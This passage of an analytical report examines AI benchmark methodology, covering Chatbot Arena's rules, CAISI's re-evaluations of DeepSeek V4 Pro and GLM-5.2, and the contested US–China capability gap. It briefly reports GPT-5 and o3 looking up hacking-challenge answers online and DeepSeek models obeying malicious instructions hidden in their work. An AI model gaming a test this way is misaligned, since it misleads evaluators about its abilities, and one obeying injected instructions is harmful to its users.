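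Willison, a programmer, wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that he was disappointed that Arena's first responses didn't address the selection of scores. He wanted a footnote next to each leading model saying how many versions its developer had tested and how they had scored. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would require Arena to publish every tested version's score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

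### The rules since then

Arena changed several rules but adopted neither of those two proposals. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish a list of retired models from June 2025 and to release all votes behind the leaderboard from July. In July, Arena began giving more weight to contests between models that appear less often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since September 2025, a model tested privately before its release has carried a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes. This deals with most of the luck in choosing among versions, if readers notice the label.

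The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, would also make it harder to repeat what Meta did with Maverick. A developer that wants a rating before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. But developers may still test several versions privately, and Arena still shares those results only with them. Arena now promises to release only a fraction of the data, which is less than it promised in its 2025 policy.

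It is harder to tell how much style still affects votes. Arena now corrects its ratings for length and formatting by default in ordinary chat, but this doesn't change how people vote. In May 2026 it reported two other biases in contests that begin partway through a conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases. The second might be partly about style, because a company's models often write alike.

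Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data, checked 500 of the leaderboard's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters had preferred an invented quotation from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge argues that voters favor answers that look competent over correct ones. Its business depends on the idea that expert judgments are better than casual ones, and some disagreement is inevitable when two answers are about equally good, but random votes would have produced about the same rate of disagreement.

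In June 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for agents that relies less on votes. It records what people do during real tasks, such as whether they download the file a model made, ask it to try again or correct it. An attractive layout should matter less there, although a user might still download a file that looks good but is wrong.

### Muse Wonder

Meta introduced the models Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on October 12, 2026. Its announcement, *Muse Wonder*, claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, which would put Meta level with or ahead of the leaders in the area where they compete hardest. In November, Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

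Some of that 21-point gap is due to timing, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only in November. Claude Opus 5.5, which was already available when Muse Wonder came out, scores 58 at maximum effort, 14 points more than Muse Wonder. The index also covers physics and factual knowledge, so a model could be excellent at some agent tasks and still score 44.

Artificial Analysis tested Muse Wonder, but not Muse Wonder Full. Arena lists the two separately. It added Muse Wonder to its agent leaderboard on October 14 and Muse Wonder Full on October 20. The score of 44 is good evidence that the standard model has not caught up in every area, but it can't settle any claim Meta makes about the Full version.

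## DeepSeek V4 Pro and independent re-evaluation

Anyone can download an open-weight model and rerun the developer's tests, though few organisations can afford to do this thoroughly for the largest models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that the model was further behind than DeepSeek's results suggested.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro as a preview on April 24. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model at its highest effort setting with three leading American models.

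| Test (% correct) | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 93.5 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| BrowseComp | 83.4 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| Apex (hard mathematics) | 38.3 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 |

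CAISI (2026) took DeepSeek's figures to mean that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek claimed less than that summary implies. It wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the frontier by roughly three to six months. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* quoted this estimate at the launch. In DeepSeek's private tests of agentic work, the model performed better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6. The two organisations' estimates therefore differed by a few months, which is less than "two months against eight" suggests.

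### Where the gap opens

CAISI reported nine tests. They are in order of V4 Pro's distance from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month.

| Test | Subject | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% | 39 |
| PortBench | Software | Held out | 44% | 60% | 78% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | Held out | 46% | 63% | 79% | 33 |
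| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

In PortBench, CAISI's own test, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and its score is the highest share of hidden checks the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, and "semi-private" means a limited number of outside parties may have seen the puzzles. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University.

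The three large gaps are too big to be due to chance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, gives standard errors for the same scores. On PortBench, V4 Pro scored 43.8 ± 5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 ± 2.6. The five-point gap on FrontierScience could easily be due to chance, since each score has an error of about three points.

The results differ from DeepSeek's partly because the re-evaluation used a different comparison model. DeepSeek compared its model with Opus 4.6, and the three large gaps shrink to 14, 16 and 17 points when measured against that model.

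Contamination doesn't explain the rest very well, although V4 Pro did badly on both held-out tests, as a contaminated model would. The largest gap in the table is on a public test. Seven of the nine tests don't appear in DeepSeek's report, and on four of those seven V4 Pro came within five points of GPT-5.5. It fell behind on hacking, on a long programming job and on unfamiliar puzzles. A developer that had concentrated on mathematics and science would get results like these even if its model had never seen a test question.

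### How CAISI ran the tests

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't leave out the ones on which V4 Pro did well. Leaving them out would have been the same kind of selection that Meta could make among 27 versions of a model, but applied to tests. Outsiders mostly can't verify the advance commitment, although CAISI's July report reused eight of the nine tests.

CAISI then ran V4 Pro on servers it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. This kept the held-out questions from DeepSeek and ensured that CAISI knew exactly which model it was testing. CAISI could not do this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, so if any developer has had a chance to collect PortBench tasks, it is an American one. Collecting them wouldn't have helped GPT-5.5 the first time CAISI tested it, but it could help later models.

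A tester that runs a model on its own servers can also set it up incorrectly. To check for this, CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, GPQA Diamond, and got 90%, the same score DeepSeek reported.

For tasks that take many steps, every model worked inside the same simple harness, in which it reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. CAISI also gave every model the same budget, which it counts in weighted tokens:

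weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

In a long run, total input is by far the largest of the three, because the model processes the history so far again at every step. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified.

### From scores to a single rating

To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index, in a simpler form that assumes scores rise equally steeply with ability on every task. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

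p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results on individual tasks from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older tests not in the table above.

The formula also implies that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio between their odds is the same however hard the task is. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to odds ten times higher. GPT-5.5's rating is 1260 and V4 Pro's is 800, so

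ratio of odds = 10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), V4 Pro's odds are 1 to 14, so it succeeds about 7% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio between the two models' odds is somewhere between 11 and 18. Opus 4.6, rated 999, has about three times V4 Pro's odds.

A 14-fold difference in odds means a smaller difference in the number of tasks solved. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed 88% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of these easy tasks and the harder ones, GPT-5.5 would score about 75% and V4 Pro about 47%, close to their actual scores on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

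V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking challenges, so CAISI also used this method to estimate its score on the whole set from those. The 32% estimate therefore depends partly on the assumption that one ability explains success on every kind of task.

That assumption is doubtful for this model. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience but lost clearly on hacking, PortBench and the puzzles, and no single scale can show both. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the method to 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from safety benchmarks, and infers the number of separate abilities from the data. A rating of 800 is a fair average of V4 Pro's results but a poor guide to how it would do on any particular kind of work.

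### Which subjects count

An average also depends on which tests it includes and how they are weighted. CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight, so the single puzzle test in the table counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. The effect is easy to see in plain averages of the scores, without item response theory.

| Average score | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
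| All five domains | 63% | 71% | 83% |
| Without hacking and puzzles | 79% | 82% | 88% |

Without those two domains, V4 Pro would be within three points of Opus 4.6, roughly where DeepSeek had put it. A government office has good reasons to care about hacking, but a company that wants help with scientific calculations might reasonably prefer the second row. Neither row includes long documents, factual recall or writing. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V4 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday Chinese writing tasks by 62.7% to 34.1%.

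CAISI's advance commitment doesn't answer this objection, because subjects chosen in advance can still happen to favor one side. Comparison with other testers helps more. Artificial Analysis also found a substantial gap, with V4 Pro eight points behind the leader on its index at the end of April. Whether the gap is widening is less certain. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows American models pulling away, while the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed fairly steady.

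### Tests that outsiders can't repeat

In enraged_camel's thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a reader called ollin offered two interpretations of the results. The charitable one was that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public benchmarks and that the model was less capable on new tasks. The uncharitable one was that the US government had found American models to be best on tests that only the government could run. Ollin added that a tester who overlooks more bugs for some models than for others can tilt the results, and wouldn't have been surprised if Chinese testers had reached the opposite conclusion.

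The uncharitable reading applies fully only to PortBench. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, although Ollin counted it as private too, and ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an independent foundation. DeepSeek or anyone else with enough computing power could repeat seven of the nine tests.

In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report describes the test in only two sentences. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises testers with private benchmarks to share a representative subset of the tasks, or at least the settings and how they reviewed the models' attempts. CAISI has published its settings, but a few sample tasks would do more to settle doubts about PortBench.

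Private testing can also be biased without anyone intending it. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, raised this concern about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nearly equal ratings on the Chatbot Arena, to represent two such companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred the copy trained on its own 61% of the time. Switching judges changed each copy's rating by about 44 points, although the bias was unintentional.

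This kind of bias can arise only when the judge can favor some answers over others for reasons other than correctness. A program checks whether a PortBench port passes its tests or a hacking attempt finds the right string. The finding therefore bears on CAISI's results mainly through FrontierScience, where a language model marks the short answers and V4 Pro did well.

### When a re-test is too harsh

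The more practical worry is that V4 Pro could have performed worse on CAISI's setup than on DeepSeek's. A server can cut off long answers, compress the model's weights enough to reduce accuracy, or discard the model's earlier reasoning between steps. Any of these would lower the scores without producing an obvious error. The prompt can matter too. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.AI recommends for the model.

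Repeating GPQA Diamond rules out the most basic faults. But the model answers each question in one go, so this is weak evidence of whether it could use its tools properly over a hundred steps. Reproducing DeepSeek's score on SWE-bench Verified would be the obvious way to check that, but the results on that benchmark differ.

| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek's report | CAISI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
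| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% | −2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | 74% | −7 |

CAISI warns that it tends to get lower scores on this test than other testers do, probably because of its prompts, harness and token budgets. The shortfall was larger for V4 Pro than for Opus 4.6, which affects the comparison between them. Some of that difference may be chance, since V4 Pro's score has a standard error of nearly three points.

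The budget could account for part of it. DeepSeek allowed its model up to 500 steps and a context of up to 512,000 tokens. A 500-step run that reread 100,000 tokens at each step would use 1 million weighted tokens on rereading alone, twice what CAISI allowed. The same token budget also costs different amounts on different models. V4 Pro's tokens are cheap, so for the same money a customer could let it work longer than a more expensive model.

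The case for a single harness is that buyers can see what each model can do without special treatment. DeepSeek's own harness was simple too, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The company cites V4 Pro's results on two tests with a wide range of unfamiliar tools as evidence that the model also works well outside DeepSeek's software. If so, a plain harness shouldn't lower its scores much.

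These faults are unlikely to explain the gap on PortBench. They would have had to turn more than 40% of the model's successes into failures to lower a true score of 78% to 44%, and CAISI would have had to miss this. A loss of five or ten points is quite possible, and it would change the estimated lag by more than the published margin of error suggests, because that margin covers only the statistical uncertainty of the fit.

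CAISI's set-up may also have favoured the American models in one respect. According to the July report, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with its outer safety filters off, to measure the most the model could do. The hacking score in that report matches the 71% from May, so both probably come from the same run. Ordinary customers use the model with the filters on and might not get the same results.

DeepSeek released the final version of V4 Pro on August 13, according to SemiAnalysis. CAISI tested the April preview, while the 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified that Vals AI listed in September is presumably the final version's score.

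### What the results cost

CAISI also compared prices and found V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with V4 Pro's cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model it found that was neither much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. GPT-5.4 mini's rating of 749 is too close to V4 Pro's 800 to rank one above the other.

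These figures cover only tasks that both models solved. A customer also pays for failed attempts and for the harder tasks that only one model can do, so the comparison could be wrong in either direction. CAISI left out PortBench because its cost method can't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

For agents, much of V4 Pro's cost advantage probably comes from its low price for input tokens the model has already processed. DeepSeek charges 1.45 cents per million of these tokens, and OpenAI charges 7.5 cents for GPT-5.4 mini. A run with 200,000 new input tokens, 5 million previously processed tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost about 59 cents with V4 Pro and 75 cents with GPT-5.4 mini, even though DeepSeek charges more than twice as much for new input.

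### A government grading its rival's models

The Decoder remarked that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and CAISI's first report on DeepSeek gave reason to think so. The office began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it and directed it to evaluate Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opens with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

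The findings were less sweeping than the announcement. The gap was widest in software and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in its work. CAISI also found that one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

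CAISI's later work is harder to dismiss as propaganda. In November 2025 it said Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed how many Chinese companies were now building strong models. In May 2026 it reversed its earlier finding on price, in DeepSeek's favour. It has also published evidence of inflated American scores. According to NIST, CAISI reviewed how models had solved a set of 40 hacking challenges and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer online, one in which OpenAI's o3 had, and none in which a DeepSeek model had.

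The office nevertheless works closely with the companies whose models it compares with China's. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new testing arrangements with American developers, which CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, called "industry collaborations". According to the same article, Fall's predecessor, a former Anthropic researcher, had reportedly lost the job after four days. There is no sign that either fact changed V4 Pro's scores, but an office whose leaders depend this much on the White House can't fully reassure sceptics in Beijing.

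In June, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) to let CAISI publish where possible, citing the V4 Pro evaluation as an example of CAISI's value. Despite the pause, the report on GLM-5.2 appeared in July, as did a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills.

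On August 13 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. His letter also asked why officials had blocked assessment reports and noted that Fall had resigned in July after three months (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The complaint about censorship is consistent with CAISI's published reports. The September 2025 report found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, but the reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not measure this.

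This omission doesn't affect the estimate of V4 Pro's abilities, but blocked reports could affect how people interpret the next estimate. Committing to certain tests in advance stops a tester from hiding individual scores, but it doesn't stop officials from withholding a whole report. If they released only the evaluations in which Chinese models did badly, the overall picture could be wrong even if each evaluation was accurate.

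By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still publishes some guidance on methods, and on November 24 it invited comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

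## GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and scores near the ceiling

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the American models at mathematics but fell far behind them on long programming jobs. In July 2026 CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on June 16. The mathematics scores are hard to interpret because of a ceiling effect. The tests had become so easy that every model scored close to the maximum, which left little room to show which was better.

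Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The table gives the percentages for GLM-5.2 and three American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the four scores.

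| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 2.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 | 3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 4.6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
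| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 31.2 |
| ExploitBench | Hacking | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| PortBench | Software | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards taking control of the program.

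GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 5 to 19 points in each of the last five rows. The first four rows alone would suggest that it had caught up, since its average there is 95.8%, slightly above Opus 4.8's 95.3%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 is also well behind the older Opus 4.6, which scored 60%, and this result contradicts Z.ai's claim about coding.

### Why the top scores bunch together

OTIS-AIME has 30 questions, which makes each one worth 3.3 points, more than the spread between the four models' scores. The scores are not multiples of 3.3, so CAISI must have averaged several attempts. Seven attempts at each question, 210 in all, would produce exactly these figures. In that case, GPT-5.5 never failed, Mythos Preview failed once, GLM-5.2 three times and Opus 4.8 six times.

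Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck in a single run, but the sample is still only 30 questions. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's score a standard error of 0.8 points, which is what the usual formula yields for 210 independent attempts. If a model's failures all come from one or two questions, the attempts aren't independent, and the standard error for a model scoring 97% on 30 questions is closer to 3 points. SMT, with 58 questions, and PUMaC, with 55, are only a little more precise. Mythos Preview came last of the four on SMT, but that ranking probably isn't meaningful because its score has a standard error of 3.5 points.

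Small set-up details also matter more when scores are this close. Z.ai's recommended prompt alone changed GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by more than the spread in scores on any of the three tests.

Flawed questions can lower the highest score that correct answers can earn. If the answer key to a 30-question test contains one mistake, a model that gets everything right scores 96.7%. Such mistakes can also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 questions out of 100, and two models answer those 3 correctly but score 96% and 94%. They appear to have failed 4 and 6 questions, a ratio of 1.5, but they really failed 1 and 3, a ratio of 3.

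It is hard to know how many questions are flawed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites a review that found invalid questions in nine benchmarks, from 2% of MMLU's mathematics section to 42% of GSM8K. The 42% figure can't be right for the whole of GSM8K, since GPT-4o scored 93% on it. The report's chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that were faulty. On that reading, the review confirmed 21 bad questions in GSM8K, and the overall rate could be very low. Still, even a rate of 2% or 3% matters when the models are 2 or 3 points apart.

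### Counting failures

The third problem is compression, and it would remain even in a perfect test with thousands of questions. A model that scores 99% fails once in a hundred questions, and a model that scores 97% fails three times as often. Two points in the middle of the scale, between 49% and 51%, make almost no difference to the failure rate. The logit transformation puts both cases on one scale:

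logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction, so the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The logits of 99% and 97% are 4.60 and 3.48, a difference of 1.12. For 51% and 49%, the difference is 0.08. If CAISI's item response formula is right, differences in logits are differences in ability, so the difference in ability between 97% and 99% is 14 times as large as that between 49% and 51%.

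On PortBench, GLM-5.2's logit is −0.34 and Mythos Preview's is 1.39, a difference of 1.73, so Mythos Preview's odds of success are 5.6 times GLM-5.2's. The next table keeps that difference fixed as the test gets easier.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Weaker model's failures for each failure of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 92.9% | 22.9 | 4.2 |
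| 90% | 98.1% | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The rows could equally describe two developers improving at the same rate on one test. Journalists would report that the follower had cut the gap from 38 points to less than one, even though the difference in ability had stayed the same.

The transformation also magnifies chance differences. On OTIS-AIME, Mythos Preview had one failure and GLM-5.2 had three, which gives Mythos Preview a lead of about 1.1 logits. On SMT, GLM-5.2 leads by about 0.9. The mathematics results are therefore compatible with a large hidden gap, but also with GLM-5.2 being as good at mathematics as Mythos Preview. Recalculating these scores can't show which is true.

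A harder test can reveal differences between models that score near the ceiling on easier ones. V4 Pro nearly tied with GPT-5.5 on these mathematics tests, but in DeepSeek's own results on the much harder Apex problems, it scored 16 points below the older GPT-5.4. It beat Opus 4.6 on both the easy tests and Apex. The easy tests therefore failed to show a real gap with OpenAI, but they correctly placed V4 Pro ahead of Anthropic's model.

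### How quickly tests fill up

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks to see how many could still separate the best models. For each one they took the difference between the first and fifth scores and divided it by its standard error. They then converted this ratio, R, into a saturation index:

S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and close to 0 when they are far apart. Applied to CAISI's results, with V4 Pro as the fifth model, it gives about 0.76 for GPQA Diamond and 0.003 for CTF-Archive-Diamond.

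Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the researchers call high saturation. The share was already 43% among benchmarks less than two years old. It was 55% among those more than five years old, but the difference could be due to chance.

The "nearly half" figure depends on how the researchers calculated the errors. To stop a few enormous tests from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so GPQA Diamond's 198 count as 14. This makes ties more common. When they used the actual numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, though the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The calculation also matters for their finding that larger tests resist saturation better, because a larger test has a smaller error and so automatically gets a lower index.

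Perhaps their most surprising result is that private tests were no less saturated than public ones. The evidence is thin, since the sample included only four private tests, but the result makes sense. Keeping a test private prevents models from memorising the answers, but a good enough model will still reach the ceiling.

Testers have responded by replacing their tests. Stanford HAI reports that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose 30 points in a year, and that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. Artificial Analysis dropped three widely used tests from version 4.0 of its index because the top models had largely mastered them, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The gap between leaders and followers will tend to narrow on an index while it keeps the same tests and widen again when it replaces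 them, as it did in version 5.

### Bloomberg's 3%

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, reported that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by 3%, the smallest gap it had recorded. Its figures had been 9% for May and 6% for June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

The figure is based on LiveBench, a test that White, Dooley and colleagues (2025) designed to limit contamination. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and ranked sixth, while the best model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4.

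(83.4 − 81.1) / 83.4 = 2.8%

By the same scores, V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's model lost 16.6, so V4.1 Flash made 14% more errors. Both percentages are correct, and neither describes a large difference. The best score on LiveBench is 83, which is not yet at the ceiling, so DeepSeek really had come close on this test.

A percentage gap between scores depends heavily on how hard the test is, so 2.8% can't be treated as the gap between two countries in AI generally. The same calculation on PortBench puts GLM-5.2 48% behind Mythos Preview, or 31% behind Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench it is 63% behind Mythos Preview, and on SMT 3% ahead.

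DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shows this within a single model. DeepSeek released it on September 10, 2026, with 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4 Pro, and announced that it would move V4 Pro's customers to the new model. In the table, the results for DeepSWE (a software test), Humanity's Last Exam and ProgramBench are DeepSeek's own, as reported in The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. The Terminal-Bench comparison, which uses one figure from DeepSeek and one from OpenAI, is from DataNorth AI's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The last column divides the American model's odds of success by V4.1 Flash's.

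| Test | V4.1 Flash | American model | Difference in score | Difference in errors | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.2 | 74.0 (Opus 5) | 0.3% ahead | 1% fewer | 1.0 |
| LiveBench | 81.1 | 83.4 (Anthropic's best) | 3% behind | 14% more | 1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.8 | 56.3 (Opus 5) | 35% behind | 45% more | 2.2 |
| ProgramBench | 20.3 | 37.0 (Opus 5) | 45% behind | 27% more | 2.3 |
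| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 57.9 (GPT-6 Astra) | 46% behind | 63% more | 3.0 |

Counting errors can understate the gap between two models when both fail most of the time. On ProgramBench, the difference in errors looks modest although Opus 5 succeeds nearly twice as often. The odds ratio works at both ends of the scale, so it is the safest of the three measures for comparing tests of different difficulty.

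The tie on DeepSWE also depends on the harness. DeepSeek published results for eight harnesses, and 74.2 was the best, as DataNorth AI points out. The same model scored 65.6 in OpenAI's Codex.

Independent testers put V4.1 Flash further behind than LiveBench did. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reported that it scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index on the day of its release. The leaders had 53 in the same month's data, which put V4.1 Flash 25% behind. In October, DeepSeek released an improved version that The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* described as closer to the frontier. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the Bloomberg report, also warned that rankings like LiveBench's change.

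### Stanford's 2.7%

The other much-quoted percentage, 2.7%, has a weaker basis. Stanford HAI concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by that much in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reported the finding for Fortune in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave both the 2.7% and Bloomberg's 3%, as if they measured the same thing.

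The 2.7% is the 39-point difference between the Chatbot Arena ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464), divided by the lower rating. But the predicted votes depend only on the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%, without changing the predicted votes.

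By Arena's formula, a 39-point lead means that Claude should win about 56 of every 100 votes between the two. This is a real but fairly small advantage, so Stanford HAI was right that Arena's visitors saw the models as close. But Stanford HAI's percentage would have made almost any gap look small. By the same method, GPT-4 led Vicuna by only 15.2% in May 2023, when its 174-point lead implied that it would win 73% of the votes between them.

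Arena ratings have no maximum, but the voting can produce something like a ceiling effect. When two models both answer an easy question well, visitors have little reason to prefer either, and their votes bring the ratings closer together. If few visitors ask hard questions, a large difference on those questions may barely affect the ratings.

### When equal scores are good enough

Someone who uses a chatbot for easy questions might reply that if most people's tasks resemble the ones every model gets right, the models are equally useful to them, and a hidden gap in ability doesn't matter in practice. Akhtar and colleagues make the related point that when a test is a valid measure of a task, saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task. A student who needs help with competition mathematics has no obvious reason to pay more for Mythos Preview than for GLM-5.2.

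Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, described the parity of Chinese models in similar terms. He told China Daily that they were broadly comparable with their leading rivals in basic capabilities but weaker at harder reasoning and tool use. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) likewise reported that American models remained more capable while Chinese ones were winning customers on price.

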